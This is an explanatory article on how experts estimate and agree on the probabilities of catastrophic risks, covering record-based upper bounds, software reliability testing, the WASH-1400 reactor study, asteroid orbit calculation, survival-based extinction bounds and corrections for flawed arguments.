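# How scientists can agree on the size of catastrophic risks, and which sizes they can assess

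## What it means to agree on the size of a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity or do comparable damage. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these disasters have never happened, so nobody can estimate their likelihood by counting past cases, and specialists on the same danger sometimes give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Governments, laboratories and companies still have to decide whether to run an experiment, build a defence or halt a project, and the right decision can depend on which estimate is closer to the truth.

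The Space Shuttle shows the problem on a much smaller scale, in a case where estimates could later be compared with the actual loss rate. NASA, the US space agency, had never lost a Shuttle until Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Afterwards, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the estimates that people inside the programme had given for the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one Shuttle. The estimate affected who flew. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's complaint that NASA's confidence had encouraged ordinary citizens to board the craft as if it were an airliner, and Challenger was carrying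 a schoolteacher. NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, or about 1 in 68. Scientists can't build up a comparable record for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

### The three parts of a risk level

A risk level is the probability of a defined event over a stated period, such as 1 in 1,000 a year. Two figures for different events or periods cannot contradict each other, and much of the apparent disagreement about catastrophes comes from comparing such figures.

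Definitions of a global catastrophe vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people. "Asteroid risk" can also refer to different events. The review puts the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide striking Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. ScienceAlert reports a calculation by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti of about 1 in 300 million for an impact large enough to cause extinction over the same period. Stuff quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in a million for extinction by asteroid.

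Authors sometimes repeat a probability but apply it to a different event. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, which includes irrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the same one in six as the probability of human extinction, alongside a 5% average from the forecasting site Metaculus for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The two numbers may differ partly because they refer to different events. The term "doom" from AI has the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use it for existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent disempowerment.

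The period matters as much, and here the correction is arithmetic. If an event has probability p in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that the event happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year comes to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. Over ten years it comes to 1%, and over a thousand years to 63%. Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years is nearly right when the result is small (10% instead of 9.5% for the century) but badly wrong when it is large. The physicist Richard Garwin once put the chance of a nuclear explosion by terrorists in the following year at 20%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) calculated that this implied a chance of nearly 90% over ten years and 99% over twenty. The blog preferred a yearly figure ten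 times lower, which would imply about 18% over ten years.

The formula can also convert a century figure into a yearly one. A risk of P over a century corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100), so Ord's one in six is equivalent to about 1 in 550 a year. This conversion can make a startling claim look more modest, or at least easier to examine. In 2016 Robinson Meyer reported in The Atlantic that an extinction event was over five times more likely than a car crash to kill the average person. *Car crash versus mass extinction event* (2016) discusses this comparison. If the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, the claim requires an extinction risk above 5% over a lifetime, so the question to debate is whether the yearly risk is above roughly 1 in 1,600.

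Both conversions assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Asteroids come close to meeting these conditions, but the danger from a technology still under development may rise as it spreads and fall once people learn to control it. It is then more honest to leave the estimate unconverted and state the period it covers.

### A ladder of probabilities

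Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The table below gives one event near each power of ten. The figures for birthdays and car accidents come from a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents the results of a tournament on such risks. The lightning figures come from woddsup and Likelier, two websites that collect odds. Woddsup credits the US National Weather Service, and Likelier works from fire-service statistics.

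| Rung | Event and period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Two people in a room of ten share a birthday | 1 in 9 | Forecasting Research Institute (comment) |
| 1 in 100 | A person dies in a car accident, over a lifetime | 1 in 100 | Forecasting Research Institute (comment) |
| 1 in 1,000 | Lightning sets fire to a given US home, in ten years | 1 in 1,000 | Likelier, converted |
| 1 in 10,000 | Lightning sets fire to a given US home, in one year | 1 in 10,400 | Likelier |
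| 1 in 100,000 | An asteroid over 1 km wide hits Earth, in the coming century | 1 in 120,000 | ÓhÉigeartaigh |
| 1 in 1 million | Lightning strikes a given person in the US, in one year | 1 in 1.2 million | woddsup |
| 1 in 10 million | A flood basalt eruption (a vast, long-lasting outpouring of lava) begins, in one year | 1 in 20–30 million | ÓhÉigeartaigh, converted |
| 1 in 100 million | An extinction-size asteroid hits Earth, in the coming century | 1 in 300 million | ScienceAlert |
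| 1 in 1 billion | A supernova or gamma-ray burst occurs in Earth's vicinity, in three months | 1 in 1–2 billion | ÓhÉigeartaigh, converted |

The rows cover different periods, and changing the period for an event moves it on the ladder. The chance of being struck by lightning is about 1 in 15,300 over an 80-year life, nearly two rungs higher than the chance in a single year. Published estimates of the chance of human extinction this century span most of the ladder.

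A rung shows how likely an event is, not how bad it would be. A householder can leave a one-in-a-million chance of losing a house to an insurer, but the same chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts, on average, to 8,000 deaths. This is why risks on very low rungs still get attention when the event is large enough.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The entry for house fires is easy to interpret because its probability is a frequency, the share of cases in which the event occurs. Lightning starts about 13,700 fires a year in some 143 million US homes, so the annual probability for a home is the first number divided by the second.

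Estimating a risk by counting past failures still involves judgement, even when the record is long. Feynman reports that Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or 1 in 25. That count included the early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and he accepted that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The estimate changed with the choice of which past flights most resembled the next one, although the record stayed the same. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the Shuttle carried people, which they said made its chance of success "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

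Human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it, so its frequency cannot be counted. For some natural hazards, researchers can count something related instead. Salotti's asteroid figure rests on the Moon's craters, which record how many large bodies have passed through this part of space. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate, based on how long the genus Homo has survived, that the probability of natural causes extinguishing humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year. This upper bound implies a probability of less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The researcher Seth Baum objects that the survival of early humans is little guide to the prospects of a civilisation with modern weaknesses. The objection is fair, and counting more fossils will not settle it. No comparable record exists for engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

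The remaining interpretation treats probability as degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given their evidence. A bet can make this precise. Someone whose degree of belief is 1 in 100 should think a ticket that pays $100 if the event occurs is worth about $1. For extinction the bet is imaginary, since no winner could collect. These degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability and should change with new evidence, but two careful people can hold different figures on the same evidence without either having made an arithmetic mistake. Ord presents his own estimates only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

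Checking a degree of belief takes many forecasts, because a single outcome rarely proves it wrong. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which 79 security experts gave the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 20%. No such attack took place (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*), so an answer of 100% was wrong, but the outcome alone cannot show whether 20% was excellent or far too high. Feedback on forecasts of catastrophes takes even longer, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy as one of the field's basic difficulties.

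### Four kinds of agreement, and an average

Figures for the risk of a one-off catastrophe are beliefs, so "consensus" on them means agreement among people, and the word can describe four quite different situations.

Experts may agree on a number, which in practice means that their estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Such agreement is most likely when they all use the same measurements. Impacts by kilometre-wide asteroids are a good candidate, because astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of these asteroids. But the shared measurements concern only the impact, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports substantial uncertainty about how many people would die afterwards.

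Agreeing on a range is easier than agreeing on a single value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gives 2.5 to 4°C as the "likely" warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists who favour different values inside that range can all accept it. But the range does not give a probability of catastrophe, because it describes a physical quantity and the worst outcomes lie above its upper end. A shared range can also be wrong. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) found that 60 of 77 experts expected between two and five new nuclear-armed states within ten years. Only North Korea became one, testing its first weapon in 2006.

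People can agree on how risks rank without agreeing on how large they are. About four-fifths of Lugar's respondents judged that a nuclear attack, if one came, would more likely come from terrorists than from a government, but they were deeply divided on whether to expect an attack at all. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave AI the highest risk of literal extinction, but specialists and generalist forecasters stayed far apart on how high that risk was. A ranking helps people divide a fixed budget among dangers, but it doesn't help them decide how large the budget should be.

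The weakest form of agreement is that a risk is not negligible. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or time period, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 80% could both sign it. The agreement was not universal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as holding that the probability is effectively zero.

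An average of experts' estimates is not a form of agreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, their mean is 10%, which none of them believes. When Lugar's survey covered the risk of a nuclear attack within five years, 32 of 82 respondents answered 5% or less, including six at or near zero, while nine answered 50% or more. The mean was 16.4% and the median 10%. CBS News then reported that "the experts estimated the risk of a nuclear attack to be 16.4 percent", presenting the mean as a joint opinion. Lugar had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues traced its citations up to 2023 and found that most documents took the results at face value.

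The choice of average can change the reported size of a risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the same answers can be reported as a risk of one in twenty or about one in six. A decision-maker who must act on a single number may need an average, but counting how many of the experts would endorse a statement shows whether it reflects a consensus. In effect, 74 of 83 experts had endorsed Lugar's range of one to three new nuclear states in five years.

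To reach a statement that passes this check, scientists first establish what sizes of probability the evidence can support, test any very small calculated figure for errors in the reasoning behind it, and ask experts for judgements where they cannot calculate a probability. They then combine and debate those judgements and write down the result. The people entitled to decide then settle what level of risk is too high and whether there is enough agreement to act.

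## Finding out which sizes of probability the evidence can support

The easiest evidence to collect about a disaster is the time that has passed without one. This evidence cannot show that the disaster is impossible, but it rules out the higher probabilities, and a short calculation gives the highest probability that remains.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial. A trial can be a flight, a calendar year or a reactor-year, which means one reactor running for one year. The chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, and when p is large a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually set the limit of luck at one in twenty, so the highest p they still accept is the solution of

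(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 100 trials without the event give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its probability, and 3,000 give about 1 in 1,000. The "95% confidence" means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record with no events would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean, as people often think, that there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below the bound, because that also depends on any other evidence.

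The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, so the bound was then about 12% per flight. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 were both below it, so nobody could have settled their disagreement by counting flights.

The same calculation is no more helpful for nuclear war. No state has attacked another with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, and 81 years without an attack give an upper bound of 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a century is 98%. A probability of 1 in a million a year fits the record equally well, so the record alone is almost useless for estimating the risk over the next hundred years. It does rule out some claims. At 10% a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without an attack would have been about 1 in 5,000. But the median answer in Lugar's survey, 20% over ten years,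 is equivalent to 2.2% a year and remains possible.

Bringing the bound down to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a nuclear attack. The rule also treats every year alike, so 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as 1995. And because the record concerns nuclear attacks of any size, the bound covers a war large enough to be a global catastrophe but can't show how much rarer such a war would be.

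### A billion hours of testing

Engineers can lengthen a product's record by testing it before anyone depends on it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out how far testing can extend that record. Their main example was the requirement that a civil airliner should suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The official requirement left out software faults, and Littlewood and Strigini asked what it would take to include them.

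Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the engineers start with no opinion about its reliability. The probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. To have even odds that a program will run for a billion hours, engineers must first watch it run for that long, which is about 114,000 years. The rule of three is stricter and would require three billion hours. Running 1,000 copies side by side would cut the 114,000 years to 114, if the test conditions matched those in service.

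Starting from no opinion can itself produce a high estimate of risk. After 81 years without a nuclear attack, the same formula gives a 45% chance (81/181) of avoiding one for the next 100 years. The implied 55% risk comes mostly from the assumption of ignorance, since the record alone was compatible with almost any level of risk.

The method still falls short when testers fix the faults they find. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers had to run the program for 22 times its average time between failures to bring that average to 289 time units, and for 70 times the average to bring it to 1,054. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the remaining faults rarely cause failures and so take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

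Other kinds of evidence, even combined, raise confidence somewhat, but by far less than the several orders of magnitude required. If a developer's 20 earlier projects all succeeded and there is no other relevant evidence, the next one still has a 1/22 chance of failing, or about 4.5%. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Two teams can write separate versions so that one catches the other's mistakes, but in experiments the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the other. An engineer who can test for only a thousand hours cannot conclude that the median life is a million hours without more or less believing it before the test begins.

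Littlewood and Strigini did not claim that such reliable products cannot exist. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly lost no more than three minutes of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this only because they had watched very many switches in use. Regulators have mostly accepted the limit on what evidence can show. British nuclear guidance of the time never credited safety software with a chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time it was needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, still recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

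### Trans-science, and whether its border moves

In 1972 Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called problems of this sort "trans-scientific". His paper *Science and Trans-Science* described them as questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". They are questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but have no practical means of answering.

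His main example was the effect of weak radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators then accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60%. So many are needed because random variation in the mutation count hides a small effect, and halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Raising the dose about 30-fold cuts the 8 billion to about 10 million, but the researcher must then guess what happens at the low dose. A finite experiment also could not show that the low dose is harmless, only put an upper limit on the harm.

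Weinberg's other example was the catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers had calculated probabilities of around 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, but he considered these figures suspect because nobody could prove the list of possible failures was complete. Checking one directly would mean building, say, 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that would not be enough, because by the rule of three, 10 million reactor-years without an accident would only support an upper bound of 1 in 3.3 million per reactor-year.

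The division between what science can and can't settle may fall within a single topic. Everyone agreed that if all the safety rods in a boiling-water reactor failed just as its turbine shut down, catastrophe would follow unless other safeguards prevented it. But qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Weinberg thought scientists' first duty in a public dispute was to say where their science ended. He noted that neither side in the bitter argument over low-level radiation had been willing to call the question unresolvable.

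His definition implies that the border can move. The mouse and reactor questions were beyond science because answering them would cost too much, and costs change. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Science and Its Limits* (1986), he suggested that the border perhaps moves towards rarer events as science progresses, but stays fuzzy.

Reactor experience was already lowering the upper bound on the probability of a core melt. A reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted in 1979, and the world's light-water reactors, the most common type, had since run for some 1,500 reactor-years without another melt. *Science and Its Limits* calculates that if the probability of a core melt were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would have been only a 22% chance of going that long without one. Weinberg expected that 500 such reactors running until 2000 without a melt would support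 a 95% upper bound of 1 in 3,000, which is the rule of three applied to 9,000 reactor-years. No light-water reactor melted in that time, but fewer than 500 were running, so the resulting bound was weaker.

Engineers can sometimes reduce a hazard so much that its unmeasured effects matter less. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation that the original rules had allowed, and Weinberg wrote that this had moved the question of the radiation's effects "towards" science. Nobody had measured the effect of the dose allowed under the original rules, but the new dose was very close to zero.

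Weinberg was less hopeful about human decisions, and doubted that social science would ever predict what individuals do the way physics predicts the path of a projectile. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy had to estimate what one man, Khrushchev, would do. Questions of value, such as how safe a reactor ought to be, lie outside science however much data we collect. So scientists can now assess the risk from asteroids much better than they once could, and the risk from reactors somewhat better, but the risk of nuclear war hardly any better.

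### Calculating an orbit

Without relying on a history of impacts, astronomers can estimate the probability that a known asteroid will hit the Earth. They measure where it is, calculate where gravity will take it, and work out what share of its possible paths hit the Earth.

A telescope in Chile first detected asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. The asteroid was about 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to about 1 in 25,000.

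A simplified version of the geometry explains why the probability rose and then fell. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across. Suppose the first observations show only that, on the day of the possible impact, the asteroid will be somewhere along a strip 1.27 million kilometres long that includes the Earth. If every position is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations then shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still inside it, the Earth now takes up 3% of the strip, so the probability has tripled although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When more observations shorten the strip until it no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls to zero. In the real calculation, some positions are more likely than others, so the probability falls towards zero without reaching it immediately. Most asteroids that reach a 3% probability should end this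 way, so the fall did not show that the 3% was a mistake.

Three centres followed the asteroid with separate software: NASA's in California, the European Space Agency's in Italy, and a group that grew out of the University of Pisa. Their figures stayed close throughout, with the European agency's peaking at 2.8%. They agreed because they used the same published observations and laws of motion, which left them few choices to make. Any astronomer who doubted a figure could repeat the calculation, and each new night's observations moved all three estimates in the same direction. Separate programs guard against a coding error at any one centre, but they guard less well against a fault in the shared observations, which would affect all three estimates.

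The method can support very small probabilities, well below 1 in a million for a given object and date. But it works only for objects that someone has found, and 2024 YR4 was not seen until it was moving away from Earth. The method is also less reliable for dates further in the future, because each close pass by a planet magnifies small errors in the calculated orbit. For undiscovered asteroids, astronomers rely on estimates of how many there are, and they may get little warning of comets from the outer solar system.

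### Multiplying component failures

Engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and in the 1970s the US government tried to calculate the probability of a rare reactor accident from the rates of these more common failures. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, took about 60 people three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and was published by the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and before the work began a senior official, Stephen Hanauer, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

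The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree begins with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree begins with the failure of one of those systems and traces backward to the broken parts, operator errors and maintenance mistakes that could cause it. The analyst multiplies probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and adds them when any one would be enough and the probabilities are small.

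Suppose a reactor pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and either of two backup pumps can then save the core. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so the probability of a burst followed by both failures is 1 in 10 million a year. No one has ever seen this happen, but each input to the calculation comes from ordinary experience.

WASH-1400 screened thousands of such sequences and estimated the total probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reactors of the kind it covered had then run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper bound of only 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so the study's estimate was 300 times lower than operating experience could confirm. The study put the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year,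 and that of its worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at about 1 in a billion. It gave the error on its probabilities as a factor of five in either direction, but acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every important sequence.

Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both past critics and past defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but its use in WASH-1400 seriously flawed. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

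One of the reviewers' main reasons was common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several parts at once. In the invented example, suppose a flood or a shared power fault stops both pumps one time in 1,000. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, which makes the sequence about eleven times as likely, although each pump is almost as reliable as before. A fault tree can include the flood only if someone has thought of it and can estimate how likely it is. The reviewers were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study had concluded.

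Other errors made the study's estimate of the risk too high. In 1975 a worker's candle started a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Many of the safety systems failed, but operators improvised ways to keep the core covered with water. Lewis and colleagues cited this as evidence that the study underestimated people's ability to adapt during an accident. They saw no way to weigh such errors against those that made the estimate too low.

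They also compared the problem with simpler ones. Nobody needs an experiment to believe that a balanced coin has a one in two chance of landing heads, and the odds set by experienced racegoers closely match the results over many races. A reactor core melt is more complicated than a coin toss and doesn't provide the steady feedback that races do. One member, Frank von Hippel, added a footnote doubting that fault trees could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The other members did not join him, but his doubt is important because a calculation that can never go below that limit adds little to the record. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

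The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. Defenders of the study thought the review had left too much unresolved. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the study's average was most likely too high, by a factor of 12. It also estimated that the error bars were 13 times too small, and so conceded the reviewers' central complaint.

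Reactor accidents have since provided part of the missing check. Three Mile Island happened after only about 700 light-water reactor-years, when the study's figure implied roughly a 3% chance that a core would have melted. *Science and Its Limits* reports that Rasmussen later allowed for an error of about a factor of ten, which widened his range to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000. Power reactors of all types have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In the three best-known accidents, five cores largely or partly melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 7,000. Both rates are higher than the study's 1 in 20,000, but within its error margin of a factor of five.

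The comparison is rough because WASH-1400 covered American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close counterpart among them. The United States has had one melt in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, which is unsurprising given the study's figure. Still, a method that many people had dismissed gave an estimate within about a factor of ten of the later record, at a time when the existing record could not support any estimate below 1 in 67. The reviewers' particular worries also proved well founded. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami then flooded the backup generators of several reactors, a common-cause failure on a large scale.

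The study did better still at ranking the routes to an accident. It found that small leaks, routine shutdowns and human error mattered more than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the review group criticized the NRC for not shifting its priorities to match. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a routine shutdown led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. A ranking can be right even when the absolute probabilities are wrong, because an error that affects all the accident sequences alike need not change their order.

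None of this experience can test the study's smallest probabilities. By the study's estimate, we would expect one accident of the worst kind it described in a billion reactor-years, and that estimate depends on the weather, the evacuation and the strength of the containment building as well as on the core. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a calculation gives the probability only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound.

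### Counting how long humanity has survived

Humanity has survived every natural threat for a very long time. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record of survival to set an upper bound on the yearly chance that natural causes of any kind, including ones nobody has identified, will drive humanity extinct.

Their reasoning is close to the rule of three. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 throughout, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been 10%, and they concluded that the risk is probably below this too. The usual 5% standard gives an upper bound of 3/200,000, or 1 in 67,000 a year, which is about 1 in 670 over a century. Fossils from Morocco suggest that the species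 may be 300,000 years old, which would lower the bound to 1 in 100,000 a year.

The bound of 1 in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from the same work. It is based on the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed and uses the looser 10% standard. At 5% the bound is about 1 in 670,000. But a genus survives as long as any of its species does, and every human species except ours has died out, including the Neanderthals, so the survival of the genus is weaker evidence about the prospects of a single species than the bound implies.

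A deeper objection is that only survivors can look back, so every species that studies its own past will find that it has not died out, however dangerous that past was. For example, if intelligent species on a great many planets each needed exactly 200,000 years to develop science and faced a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000, only about one in 22,000 of them would last long enough. Every survivor that applied the rule of three to its 200,000 years without extinction would conclude that its yearly risk was below 1 in 67,000, which is less than a third of the true value.

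This example depends on a fixed waiting time. If people who study their species' past could instead appear at any point in its history, a high extinction risk would mean that most of them lived early, with only a short record behind them. A long record would then be evidence of low risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors examined several models of when observers appear and judged that the bias was unlikely to change their bounds much. Nobody knows which model is true, so their reply only weakens the objection.

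Other species' lifespans provide a stronger check, because no human observer's existence depended on those species surviving, so this selection effect cannot have shaped the evidence. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and *Homo erectus* lasted well over a million. These lifespans imply yearly extinction risks of about 1 in a million. They are consistent with the bound from human survival, though humans, with towns and farms on every inhabited continent, may be much harder to kill off than a typical mammal.

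The bound covers only dangers that were present throughout the record, so it excludes nuclear war. Baum's objection applies even to the old natural threats, because a volcanic winter that foragers in scattered groups survived might do different damage to a society that depends on harvests and trade. Physicists have also argued from survival that particle colliders are safe.

The table gives the smallest probability that each kind of evidence can support. The entry for fault trees is a judgement based on the reactor record, and the others follow from the calculations above.

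| Type of evidence | Smallest probability it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record of n trials | An upper bound of about 3/n, such as 3.7% a year for nuclear attack | Treats past and future trials as alike |
| Software testing | An upper bound of about 3 divided by the failure-free hours; 1 in a billion per hour is out of reach | Test conditions may differ from those in service |
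| Orbit calculation | Below 1 in a million for a known asteroid on a given date | Leaves out undiscovered objects |
| Fault trees with good component data | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, to within roughly a factor of ten | Missed sequences and common-cause failures |
| Survival of *Homo sapiens* | An upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 a year | Covers natural causes only, and only survivors can count |
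| Survival of the genus *Homo* | An upper bound of about 1 in 670,000 a year | The genus outlived most of its species |

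## Testing a very small calculated probability

A calculation can give a probability far too small for experience to confirm. WASH-1400, for example, put the worst accident at 1 in a billion per reactor-year. When a figure is that small, a mistake in the reasoning may be far more likely than the disaster. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues worked out how much the possibility of a mistake should change the figure.

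### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose a team of physicists calculates that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. Their figure assumes that their argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

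The bar means "given that", so P(X|A) is the physicists' estimate of 1 in a billion. P(not A) is the chance of argument failure, meaning a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument has such a flaw.

In the example that Ord and colleagues give, the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. They also think catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The total is

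(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the physicists had called the catastrophe impossible, P(X|A) would be zero and the total would still be 1 in a million.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. An extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a risk of 10%, or to a householder worried about fire. Even if a mistake could just as easily have made the physicists' figure too high as too low, correcting it could raise a figure of 1 in a billion by far more than it could lower it, because a probability can't fall below zero.

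Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often careful arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2% of cases, despite having strong reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these studies examined risk assessments, and physicists may make fewer mistakes than doctors, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 for risk assessments is only a reasonable guess, but it would take extraordinary confidence to put the rate at 1 in a billion.

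### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In an asteroid forecast, for example, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, and the model is the astronomer's choice of which planets to include and what positions and speeds to give them. The calculations are the arithmetic done with that model. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's theory is for most orbits.

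If arithmetic slips are independent of the other two kinds of flaw, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

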